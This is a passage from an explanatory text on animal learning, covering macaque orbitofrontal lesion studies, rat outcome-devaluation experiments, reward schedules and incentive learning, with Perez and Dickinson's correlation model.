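Guthrie and George Horton tried to support this view by photographing cats as they escaped from a puzzle box. A cat could open the door by touching a pole, and many cats repeated nearly the same movement each time, often rubbing against the pole. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard offered a simpler explanation. Cats rub against objects as a greeting, and they rubbed against the pole when a person was in view, even when rubbing brought no reward. The original cats may have been greeting the experimenters. This weakens Guthrie's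 evidence, but a stimulus-response link could still form in one trial.

A system that stores values can learn just as fast. Suppose a program keeps one number for each picture, representing how good it is to lick when that picture appears. After each lick, the program replaces that picture's number with the value of the latest outcome (in reinforcement learning terms, its learning rate is 1). One drop of salt is enough to make it stop licking at the square, although all it stores about the salt is a low number.

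| What the learner uses | Response to the square after one salty lick | Response to the triangle on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| A separate value for each picture, with a learning rate of 1 | Stops licking | Still holds back |
| A rule that only one picture is good at a time | Stops licking | Licks |

The program can learn to lick at the triangle only by trying it, perhaps by chance, but a single taste of juice is then enough. Both learners learn as fast as possible from each outcome, so the difference between them is whether experience with one picture affects the response to the other. Even the rule in the second row needs only a record of which picture is good. It would work the same way whether or not the learner represented juice as something it currently wanted.

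### Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

If the orbitofrontal neurons produce the switch, damage to this region should make monkeys slow to change their choices. For decades it appeared to, because macaques without the region kept choosing objects that no longer led to food, and patients with damage there made similar mistakes. But surgeons usually removed the tissue by suction, which can also cut nerve fibres that pass through or near the region to other parts of the brain.

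In a 2013 study, *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues injected seven macaques with a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres, destroying about 77% of the target region on average. They compared these monkeys with 12 that had no surgery and with three from earlier studies whose orbitofrontal cortex had been removed by suction.

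In the reversal test, the monkeys chose between two objects, one of which covered half a peanut. Once a monkey chose correctly on at least 28 of 30 trials one day and 24 of 30 the next, the experimenters moved the peanut to the other object. The monkeys went through nine reversals. Those with toxin lesions did as well as the monkeys without surgery, while those with suction lesions made many more errors.

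The other main test changed the value of the food. The monkeys first learned about 60 pairs of objects. The correct object covered one food, such as raisins, in half of the pairs and a different food in the other half. The experimenters then let each monkey eat as much as it wanted of one food and offered it choices between objects that covered the two foods. Healthy monkeys mostly chose objects that led to the food they had not just eaten. Monkeys with either type of lesion shifted their choices much less. When the monkeys with lesions could see the foods themselves, their choices suggested that they could still tell the foods apart and had not lost their preferences.

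Rudebeck and colleagues removed a strip of tissue only 3 mm wide from the back of the region in three monkeys to check whether damaged fibres explained the earlier results. The cut caused a reversal problem similar to the one after removal of the whole region. It also made the monkeys less afraid of a moving toy snake, as the larger suction lesions had.

| Damage | Reversing a choice between objects | Avoiding objects that lead to a food the monkey is full of | Fear of a toy snake |
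|---|---|---|---|
| Suction, whole region | Impaired | Impaired | Reduced |
| Toxin, fibres spared | Normal | Impaired | Normal |
| Suction, narrow strip at the back | Impaired | Not tested | Reduced |

These results show that macaques without most of their orbitofrontal neurons can still keep track of where food is, but have trouble using its current value to choose an object. A reversal requires the first ability, because the peanut is now under a different object but is worth as much to the monkey as before. The monkey needs the second ability after a large meal of raisins, when it no longer wants the raisins even though they are still in their usual place.

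*Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports that monkeys with damage to this region, which neighbours the orbitofrontal cortex, had trouble following a strategy but adjusted normally in the food-value test, when they were full of one food. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage showed the opposite pattern. This makes it unlikely that they failed the food-value test simply because it is harder and therefore more sensitive to brain damage.

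Later work supports a role for the orbitofrontal cortex in tracking what food is worth. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015) temporarily switched off parts of it in macaques. To adjust their choices after eating their fill of a food, the monkeys needed the rear part, area 13, while they were eating and the front part, area 11, when they later chose between objects. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* reports that monkeys with damage to these areas from infancy also had trouble adjusting to a change in a food's value, although they could reverse their choices normally.

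### Can the two sets of results fit together?

Rolls and his co-authors have continued to argue that the orbitofrontal cortex is important for reversal. In the 2020 paper, Rolls and colleagues say that activity in the outer part of this region is probably necessary, because patients with orbitofrontal damage fail to switch in an almost identical task. Rolls and Deco add that patients with surgical damage often stayed with a choice after a large loss and often abandoned one that had just been rewarded. But surgery in people can also cut passing fibres, so the evidence from these patients does not resolve the problem that Rudebeck and his colleagues identified.

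The location of the damage offers a better defence. The toxin lesions covered areas 11, 13 and 14, whereas the activity in the human scans was centred on area 12, further to the side. The monkeys may have reversed their choices normally because area 12 was intact. But later toxin lesions in this neighbouring cortex also spared simple object reversals, though they impaired choices that depended on how likely each reward was.

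The tasks differ as well. Rudebeck's monkeys saw both objects at once, so a monkey that avoided the object that had just failed would automatically take the other one. Rolls's monkeys saw one picture at a time and had to start licking at a picture that had recently meant salt. The toxin-lesioned monkeys responded normally to both rewards and errors in a trial-by-trial analysis, but this is not quite the same test. Repeating Rolls's task with toxin-lesioned monkeys, including some with damage to area 12, would help.

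Reversal may also depend on several regions at once. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* (Sallet, Noonan and colleagues, 2020) links it to a network of areas across the frontal cortex of macaques. Rudebeck and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex normally contributes a little to reversal, and that other regions can take over when it is missing. If so, the responses of the neurons that Rolls recorded could change with the swaps even if the monkey can switch without those neurons. Many of them also stop responding to a picture of food when the monkey is full, which fits the lesion evidence that the region helps to track a food's current value.

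*Orbitofrontal Cortex and Outcome Expectancies* (2011) describes rats that learned to visit a well after a smell that signalled sugar water and to stay away after one that signalled bitter quinine. Rats with orbitofrontal damage learned this normally, but they needed about twice as many trials as healthy rats when the smells first swapped meanings. But only about 25% of the orbitofrontal neurons that distinguished the smells reversed their preference, compared with 55–60% in part of the amygdala, and rats even learned more slowly when orbitofrontal neurons did reverse. The chapter proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex predicts the specific outcome, and that other regions learn from the mismatch when the prediction is wrong. This would explain why damage slows reversal even though the orbitofrontal cortex does not store the new associations faster than other regions.

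Burke, Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *Orbitofrontal inactivation impairs reversal of Pavlovian learning*, traced the impairment to animals' difficulty in starting to respond to the previously unrewarded cue when the orbitofrontal cortex was switched off. The monkeys' switch also requires them to start choosing a previously unrewarded picture, which a separate value for each picture cannot explain.

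The effects of a change in food value also depend on the task. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) damaged the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and then made a food less valuable. The rats failed to adjust their responses to a cue that signalled the food, but they still adjusted when they had learned to perform an action for it, such as pressing a lever.

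## Rats that stop working for food that made them ill

In 1980 the Cambridge psychologist Christopher Adams published an outcome devaluation experiment that seemed to support Thorndike. He trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness until they stopped wanting it. When he tested them without giving any food, they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that two earlier studies, from 1974 and 1975, had also failed to find an effect of devaluation.

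A year later, Adams and his colleague Anthony Dickinson got the opposite result. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes two experiments in which rats pressed a lever less once the food they had worked for had made them ill. The rats had no chance to press the lever between falling ill and taking the test, and the test provided no food. They could not have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so they must have stored something during training about the food that pressing produced.

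### The procedure and its controls

Adams and Dickinson's procedure has four stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for one food, such as sugar pellets. It also gets a second food, such as grain pellets, whatever it does.
2. The experimenter removes the lever, gives the rat one of the foods and then injects it with lithium chloride, a salt that upsets the stomach. The experimenter repeats this until the rat refuses that food.
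3. The lever returns, but pressing it produces nothing. This is the extinction test.
4. Pressing the lever produces food again. This is the reacquisition test.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* gives the timings for a simpler version with one food. On each of three days, rats received 40 free deliveries of the food in the test chamber, about 30 seconds apart, and then an injection. Half got lithium chloride and the other half harmless salt water. A 10-minute extinction test took place a day after the last injection, and a 15-minute reacquisition test followed the next day. The extinction test has to be short because rats that earn nothing soon stop pressing, which would hide any difference between the groups. Feeding the rats in the test chamber also makes sense, since a rat that had only been ill somewhere else might still expect the food in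 the chamber to be good.

The second food controls for the general effects of illness. A rat that has repeatedly felt ill in the chamber might press less because it is weak, afraid of the place or less interested in any food. Adams and Dickinson therefore made every rat ill. One group learned to avoid the food it had worked for, and the control group learned to avoid the free food. These general effects should have reduced pressing equally in both groups, but the first group pressed less. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

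No pellets arrive during the extinction test, so the rat cannot learn from tasting them. If the dispenser still worked, even a rat with only a habit would press less, because the pellets would now disgust it and pressing would no longer bring satisfaction. During the test, the habit can still weaken from lack of reward, but it should weaken at the same speed in both groups.

Experimenters also check how much of the food the rats will still eat, because a rat that keeps pressing might still like the food. For example, *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports that pairing a saccharin solution with lithium chloride reduced rats' intake from 26.9 ml to 4.3 ml over three days.

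The reacquisition test checks whether the food still works as a reward for pressing. Adams and Dickinson used this test to confirm that the control group's aversion to the free food was about as strong as the other group's aversion to the food they had earned. Without this check, a critic could say that the control rats pressed more because their aversion was weaker.

Testing rats with the pellets restored matters most when devaluation doesn't reduce their pressing in extinction. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press from signals in the chamber. After the experimenters paired the food with illness, the rats still chose the correct lever and pressed it as often as healthy controls in extinction. Once pressing earned pellets again, they pressed less than the controls. The pellets had clearly lost their value, so a weak aversion cannot explain why the rats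 kept pressing in extinction.

### A small experiment in numbers

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, used a different control for illness. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for water. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do this in the opposite order. The rats then had one 30-minute session in which the sequence earned a sugar solution instead.

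Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after this session. The other eight received the same dose six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In the sugar session itself, before any rat had been ill, the two groups performed the actions at similar rates:

| Time of the injection | First action, times per minute | Second action, times per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the session | 5.8 | 6.9 |
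| Six hours later | 5.5 | 6.5 |

In the extinction test the next day, both groups performed each action fewer than 3.5 times per minute on average. The immediate-illness group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the groups did not differ on the first action. When the actions earned sugar again two days later, the groups started at similar rates, but the immediate-illness group soon cut back on both actions.

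The aversion was therefore strong enough to affect the first action, but did so only after the rats had encountered the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that actions immediately before eating are partly under Pavlovian control, whereas earlier actions in a sequence depend on the value the animal has experienced. On this account, the rat may have to taste the food again before it changes its earlier actions. Adams and Dickinson's rats had tasted the food again before the test because it was paired with illness several times.

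This makes a positive result harder to interpret. If an action comes just before the food, a drop in how often rats perform it may reflect a conditioned response to the food's location rather than a decision based on what the action produces.

### Two actions and two foods

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) used each rat as its own control. They trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, each of which earned a different food. They then paired one of the foods with illness and tested the rats in extinction, when neither action earned food. The rats cut back on the action that had earned the food paired with illness, relative to the other action.

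A general loss of motivation cannot explain this result. A rat that felt weak, disliked the chamber or had a lower drive in Hull's formula should have cut back on both actions. The rats' actual behaviour depended on which action had produced which food, and a habit does not include that information.

Balleine and colleagues report that Rescorla later got the same effect after pairing a food with illness only once. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a more recent version of the design, in which rats went through five two-day cycles. On one day of each cycle, they ate one food before an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. On the other day, they ate a second food before an injection of salt water. Half of the rats were made ill after eating pellets and half after a sugar solution, so an ordinary preference for one food could not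 be mistaken for an effect of devaluation.

Another possible explanation is that the rat avoids the lever without knowing what pressing it does. The lever and the chain are different objects, so the sight of the lever may come to signal pellets through stimulus-reinforcer learning, and the rat might avoid that signal after pellets have made it ill. Excluding this explanation requires a single object that the rat pushes one way for one food and the opposite way for the other food.

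### Ratio and interval schedules

These controls don't explain why Adams found no effect in 1980. Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to the schedule, the rule for which presses earn food. The unsuccessful experiments all used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule.

On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of earning a pellet, for example 1 in 10. This is like searching for food in a place where it never runs out. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time, and the next press collects it. Further presses earn nothing until another pellet becomes available. Perez and Dickinson compare this to a flower that refills with nectar after a visit.

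Suppose one rat's presses earn a pellet 1 time in 10, while another rat's next pellet becomes available, on average, 60 seconds after it collects the last one. If the second rat presses five times a minute, or once every 12 seconds, it collects each pellet about 6 seconds after it becomes available. It therefore gets a pellet about every 66 seconds, or 55 an hour. If it presses four times as fast, the delay falls to about 1.5 seconds, but it still gets a pellet only about every 61.5 seconds.

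| Presses per minute | Pellets per hour on the ratio schedule | Pellets per hour on the interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 55 |
| 10 | 60 | 57 |
| 20 | 120 | 59 |

Pressing four times as fast brings the first rat four times as many pellets, but brings the second rat only four more an hour. Perez and Dickinson write the two relationships as follows, where *B* is the number of presses per minute and *Y* is the number of pellets per minute:

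ratio schedule: *Y* = *nB*

interval schedule: *Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

In the example, *n*, the chance that a press earns a pellet, is 0.1, and *t*, the average interval in minutes, is 1. The constant *a* depends on how the rat spaces its presses, and is 0.5 if it spaces them evenly. On the interval schedule, *Y* cannot exceed one pellet a minute, however fast the rat presses.

The 1980 and 1981 experiments may have differed in other ways, so Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared the schedules directly. They trained rats on an interval schedule and recorded how often a press earned food. They then paired each of these rats with one on a ratio schedule, set so that a press had the same chance of earning food. After the experimenters paired the food with illness, only the ratio-trained rats pressed less in the test.

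They also ran the comparison the other way round, arranging for the interval-trained rats to get food as often per minute as partners on a ratio schedule. Again, only the ratio-trained rats responded to devaluation. These rats had pressed faster than the interval-trained rats for the same amount of food, so each press had been less likely to earn any.

This second result is a problem for theories in which goal-directed learning depends mainly on how likely an action is to produce a reward, as it does in many standard reinforcement learning models. The rats that took the food's value into account were the ones with the lower chance of food per press.

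### Learning from a correlation

Perez and Dickinson propose that goal-directed learning depends on whether pellets arrive faster when the rat presses faster. In their model, the animal divides the recent past into short samples and remembers how many presses and pellets each one contained. Their simulations use 20 samples of 20 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total. The model then calculates the correlation between the number of presses, *b*, and the number of pellets, *r*:

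correlation = covariance of *b* and *r* / (standard deviation of *b* × standard deviation of *r*)

An invented example with four samples shows how this works:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Correlation with presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | |
| Pellets on a ratio schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pellets on an interval schedule | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

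A real ratio schedule involves chance, so its correlation would be below 1, but it would usually be higher than an interval schedule's.

The rat's goal-directed strength, *g*, depends on the latest correlation and on the average of earlier ones. A separate system builds up habit strength, *h*, which rises after a rewarded press and falls by a smaller amount after an unrewarded one. In simplified form, the two add up:

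tendency to press = (*I* × *g*) + *h*

*I* is 1 if the rat wants the food and 0 if it does not. Devaluation therefore removes the goal-directed part of the pressing and leaves the habit. In simulations of the 1983 experiment, *g* reached about 0.4 by the third session on the ratio schedule but stayed close to zero on the interval schedule.

Perez and Dickinson add the two systems together because, in the 1983 results, the ratio-trained rats pressed about as much as the interval-trained ones after devaluation. Rewards had been equally likely in both groups, so the habit system should have learned the same amount in each. On their account, the ratio-trained rats' extra pressing had come from the goal-directed system, and devaluation removed it. This is a sensible reading, but they built the model to fit these results, so the results aren't an independent test of it.

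An experiment with delayed rewards provides some further support. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) found that delivering the food 20 seconds after each press eliminated the effect of devaluation. In the simulations, a 20-second delay puts each pellet in a later sample than the press that earned it, which lowers the correlation. But many other theories also predict that a delay makes it harder to learn what an action produces.

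Other evidence suggests that correlation is not the whole explanation. In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed cites work by Eric Garr and colleagues in which rats did respond to devaluation after training on interval schedules with frequent rewards. Reed suggests that animals respond in bursts, in which the first response is mostly a habit triggered by the surroundings and the later ones are goal-directed. Ratio schedules produce more of these later responses, so devaluation would reduce responding more after ratio training. The devaluation experiments that Reed offers in support used people, and he knew of no earlier study in any species that had measured how devaluation affects the two kinds of response.

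### Giving the food away

Devaluation tests whether the rat acts on its desire for the food. Goal-directed action also requires a belief about what pressing causes. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these two requirements the desire criterion and the belief criterion.

To test the belief, experimenters can use contingency degradation, which means making the food just as likely without a press as with one. Hammond (1980) was the first to do this with rats that could press freely. According to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, he trained 57 rats to press a lever for water and controlled the chance of a reward separately for seconds with and without a press. The difference between these chances measures how much pressing matters. For example, if a press has a 0.05 chance of producing water and no water arrives otherwise:

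contingency = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

If each second without a press also has a 0.05 chance of bringing water:

contingency = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

At a contingency of zero, the rat gets about three rewards a minute whether it presses or not. Hammond's rats pressed less when he reduced the contingency to zero or made it negative. Lack of reward cannot explain the decline, because a press was as likely to produce water as before.

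However, the rats may have had less time to press because they were drinking the free water. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1998 experiment in which Balleine and Dickinson addressed this problem by varying the type of free food. Hungry rats pressed a lever that produced one food with a probability of 0.05. The experimenters then began delivering free food with a probability of 0.05 in each second without a press. Some rats got the food they were already working for, and others got a different one.

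The rats that got a different food pressed more. Handling and eating the free food should have taken about as much time in both groups, but only the rats with the different food could still change what they received by pressing. The result is also difficult for a simple habit account, because either food might strengthen whatever the rat is doing when the food arrives, such as waiting by the tray, and should therefore compete with pressing equally in both groups.

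The rats given one food may also have grown tired of it, since they ate much more of it. That would reduce pressing by changing what they wanted rather than what they believed. A later extinction test, with the rats hungry again, would help separate these explanations.

### Long practice

Perez and Dickinson credit Adams with first reporting, in 1982, that long training can make rats' lever-pressing insensitive to devaluation. Some of his rats made 100 presses for food before he devalued it, and others made 500. In the extinction test, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats that had made 100.

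Perez and Dickinson's theory attributes this to how steadily a practised rat presses. A new rat presses at an uneven rate, so it experiences both fast and slow periods and can detect a correlation. A practised rat presses at a nearly constant rate, so the correlation in its memory declines, and *g* falls while *h* continues to grow.

The theory therefore predicts that long practice will not produce a habit if the rat's pressing keeps varying. On a fixed-interval schedule, where food always becomes available after the same delay, animals press slowly just after a reward and faster as the next one approaches. DeRusso and colleagues (2010) gave some animals extended training on this kind of schedule and others on one with random intervals. Devaluing the food still reduced pressing in the fixed-interval group, but not in the random-interval group.

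Training with a choice between actions can also keep them goal-directed. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained one group of hungry rats with two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for a sugar solution, both on interval schedules. A second group had one lever, which earned one of the foods on the same kind of schedule, and received the other food free at a similar rate. After extended training, the experimenters devalued one of the foods and tested the rats with a single lever. The rats trained with a choice pressed less if that lever had earned the devalued food. For the second group, it made no difference which food had been devalued.

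The experiment tests two explanations of why choice might matter. Peter Holland suggested in 2004 that rats trained with one food gradually forget its particular taste and remember only that it is good. On this view, working for two foods would keep the difference between them relevant. But both of Kosaki and Dickinson's groups ate both foods, and only one group remained goal-directed. Holland could still be right if rats pay less attention to the taste of free food than to the taste of food they have earned.

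Another explanation for the difference between schedules is that interval schedules reward pausing. The longer the rat waits after one press, the more likely the next press is to earn food, and this may somehow encourage habits. Perez and Dickinson reject this explanation because both groups trained on interval schedules that rewarded pauses. Their own theory can account for the result if a rat with two levers keeps switching between them, since its rate of pressing each lever then rises and falls.

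But choice does not always protect against habits. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward* describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which rats had many sessions of choosing between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever. They chose cocaine only about 27% of the time. After the experimenters paired saccharin with illness, the rats drank much less of it, but in extinction they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, and as much as healthy rats did. It may matter that one of the rewards was a drug, or that the rats made separate choices instead of moving freely between levers.

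Results on practice without a choice are also mixed. Perez and Dickinson list several independent studies that support Adams, but also one by Jonkman and colleagues (2010), whose rats remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* found no effect of devaluation in extinction after extended training, either in two interval-trained groups or in one ratio-trained group. The ratio-trained rats had worked for sweetened alcohol, so their result may not hold for ordinary food.

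More recently, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, tested whether practice might strengthen goal-directed control. They trained one group of rats to press a fixed number of times for each reward and another to press a random number of times. Goal-directed control seemed to grow over time in both groups. In further tests, rats that had earned food with every press also remained goal-directed after long training, whether the experimenters devalued the food by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them ill.

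Perez and Dickinson's theory could explain the behavior of the rats that earned food with every press. For these rats, pellets rise and fall almost exactly with presses, so even small changes in pace produce a high correlation between the two. But Adams's rats also trained on ratio schedules, and five times as much practice made their pressing insensitive to devaluation. To explain both results, the theory would require that Adams's rats pressed more steadily than Garr's. Experimenters could check this by recording the time of every press.

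The amount of practice alone therefore does not predict whether a rat will stop working for food it no longer wants. Finding no effect of devaluation is also weaker evidence than finding one, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect. Experiments that compare different amounts of practice on the same schedule, with enough rats to detect a partial loss of sensitivity to devaluation, would give a better estimate of how often practice creates a habit.

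## Learning a food's new value by tasting it, and the role of feeling

A hungry rat usually works harder for food than one that has just eaten, but in 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine reported an exception. He trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, then made them hungry and tested them in extinction, when pressing no longer produced food. Hunger increased pressing in rats that had already eaten that food while hungry, but had no detectable effect in the others.

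Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) report in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* that Balleine found the same effect in the opposite direction. Rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the pellets while full.

The rats in the first experiment were hungry and knew that pressing the lever brought food, but they had no experience of what that food was worth to them when hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call the missing step incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state. On this account, a rat needs to have learned both what pressing produces and how good that outcome is.

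The effect may be hard to notice outside the laboratory, because adult animals have eaten their usual foods many times, both hungry and full. But it qualifies Rolls's claim that hunger raises the value of food. Hunger may make food taste better immediately, but the rat's learned actions do not reflect this until it has eaten the food while hungry.

### The same result with thirst

Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested whether the rule also holds for thirst. Their rats learned to press a lever for a flavoured sweet or starchy solution when they were not thirsty. Before this training, and again just before the test, the rats drank the solution in a separate cage, half of them while thirsty and half while not. Half of each group then took the extinction test while thirsty. Four of the 32 rats never learned to press, which left seven in each of the four groups.

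| State when drinking in the separate cage | State during the test | Pressing in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | Low |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | Low |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | Low |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | Higher than in the other three groups |

Hull's theory predicts that both thirsty groups would press more, because thirst raises drive, but only one did. When pressing produced the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed much more than the other groups. The solution was therefore about equally rewarding to both thirsty groups once they could taste it, and they had differed earlier because of what they had learned about it.

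Another experiment used two levers that produced different solutions. Each rat had drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were thirsty and tested with both levers, they favoured the one that had produced the solution they had drunk while thirsty. A general increase in energy or excitement would have affected how much they pressed both levers.

### A second taste after illness

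Illness gives a similar result. Balleine and colleagues describe two ways illness might make a rat value a sugar solution less. The sugar might become a signal for illness, in which case one pairing should be enough to reduce pressing. Or the illness might change only how the rat will react to the taste, so the rat would have to drink the sugar again and experience the new reaction before it valued the sugar less.

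In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson tested these possibilities by training thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and then making them ill once. Some of the rats later drank the solution again, away from the lever. In the extinction test, only these rats pressed less. The others pressed as though they had never been ill, but stopped as soon as pressing let them taste the sugar again.

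Rescorla's result with a single illness, mentioned earlier, conflicts with this. After a food was paired with illness, his rats performed the action that had earned it less often, even though they had not tasted the food again.

Balleine and his colleagues attribute the disagreement to a small difference in equipment. In their chambers, a rat had to push a panel to reach the food tray after pressing the lever. A single illness reduced panel-pushing even before the rat tasted the food again, but did not reduce lever-pressing. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before reaching the food. When Balleine's group removed their panel, lever-pressing also responded directly to changes in hunger.

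The experiment with a chain and a lever in sequence, described earlier, fits this explanation. In a second version of the experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after earning sugar, and then half drank sugar again while the other half drank water. Tasting sugar again made the rats perform the first action in the sequence less, but it did not affect the second action.

This difference between actions close to the food and actions further away explains both sets of results, but it also means that a detail as minor as a flap in front of the food tray can affect whether a rat needs a second taste.

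The method of devaluation also matters. An animal that eats its fill of a food tastes it while its value is falling, so it gets the experience that incentive learning requires. This could be why monkeys in Murray and her colleagues' experiments needed one part of the orbitofrontal cortex while they were eating and another when they later made their choices. A single injection after a meal lets researchers study the change in the body separately from the second taste of the food.

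### A lever that signals salt

Rats can change their behaviour towards something without tasting it again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave 12 rats a solution about three times as salty as seawater, which rats normally find disgusting. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered the solution straight into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution in the same way, and a third lever signalled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

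The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected them with drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt.

The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the rats saw the salt lever, they approached it, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. The salt solution had tasted disgusting to them every time they had tried it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

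Salt suits this experiment because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium. Their food contains plenty, so they could not have learned earlier in life that strong salt tastes good when the body needs it.

Later tests confirmed that the drugs had changed how the salt tasted to the rats. When the rats got the salt solution again, they stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, as rats do with sweet tastes, and showed less than half as many signs of disgust as before. Overnight they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Pairing the lever with the now pleasant salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it had been on its own. Once the rats had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution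 again.

Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from the 2009 model. Leaving out a term for later events, it is:

pull of the cue = learned value + log *κ*

The Greek letter *κ* (kappa) represents the present state of the brain's motivational systems. It is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2, and that salt appetite raises *κ* to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4:

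pull of the cue = −2 + 4 = 2

The rat now approaches a lever that it used to avoid, and it has learned nothing new in between.

As written, the formula would also make the third lever more attractive, but the rats continued to ignore it. The increase has to apply only to cues for salt, so the rats must have remembered which lever came before a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the rats remembered the sensation of saltiness, not its value. The attraction therefore depended on an expected outcome, even though the rats did not have to act to obtain it.

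Training with the sugar lever may have helped, since it had already taught the rats that a metal lever can be attractive. But it could not be the whole explanation, or the rats would have approached the third lever too.

### Actions that produce salt

Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats with a new appetite for salt did not perform learned actions that would have produced it until they had tasted salt in their new state. This is another example of incentive learning, and it suggests that cues and learned actions get their value in different ways.

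Not all the evidence fits this division. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats increase actions associated with salt when they lack sodium, even if they have never lacked it before. Robinson and Berridge mention similar results from the 1960s in rats that pressed a lever for salt. They point out that such a lever is also a cue for salt. The rat may press it because the lever has become attractive, without having worked out that salt is now worth getting.

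These explanations are hard to separate when the lever is fixed in one place. A better test would use an action that does not take the rat towards a salt-related object, and would compare rats that had tasted salt in the new state with rats that had not.

### Cues that increase pressing

A cue can also increase an action that the animal learned without it, an effect called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. The usual experiment has three stages. First, a tone signals food pellets, which arrive whatever the rat does. Second, in separate sessions without the tone, the rat learns to press a lever for pellets. Third, the experimenter plays the tone while the lever is available but no pellets arrive.

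The rat presses more while the tone is on. It never earned a pellet by pressing during the tone, so reward could not have directly strengthened a link between the tone and pressing. The tone must increase pressing in some other way.

In general transfer, a cue for one reward increases an action that earned a different reward. This effect depends on the animal's needs, so a cue for food should increase the action more when a rat is hungry. In outcome-specific transfer, the cue favours the action that earned the same reward. If a tone has signalled pellets, the rat presses the lever that earned pellets more than the one that earned sugar solution.

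Rescorla found in 1994 that the specific effect persisted even after the pellets had made the rat ill. The tone still favoured the action that had earned the devalued food. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that the tone brings the food to mind, which primes the action associated with it, whether or not the rat wants the food. A rat can evidently be sensitive to which outcome an action produces without taking the outcome's current value into account.

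This complicates devaluation tests, because the sight and smell of the chamber have also preceded food many times and could support pressing in the same way. If a rat keeps pressing for a food it no longer likes, it may have formed a habit, or these cues may be sustaining an action it would otherwise have given up.

General transfer also seems to grow with training. In 2004 Peter Holland found that a food cue had a larger effect on rats' pressing as training made it less sensitive to devaluation. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, reduce the effect of reward cues on pressing but leave rats' facial reactions to pleasant tastes unchanged. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use such findings to distinguish "wanting", the pull of a reward and its cues, from "liking", the reaction to the reward itself.

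They apply this distinction to addiction, in which a cue can make someone want a drug that they barely enjoy. Moors suggests instead that a drug that no longer gives pleasure may still serve other goals, or that taking it may have become a goal in itself. In her view, the drug has kept some of its value, and the person's behaviour could still be goal-directed.

### Watermelon in Palermo

Dickinson traces his interest in incentive learning to a holiday in Sicily. One hot day, in a market square in Palermo, he ate his first watermelon and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty again and walked back to the square for more watermelon, but when he tasted it, it was disgusting.

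He had acquired an aversion without knowing it, and he still set out for the market. His rats likewise still pressed for sugar after one illness. Dickinson and Balleine admit that a holiday memory is weak evidence, but it introduces their theory well.

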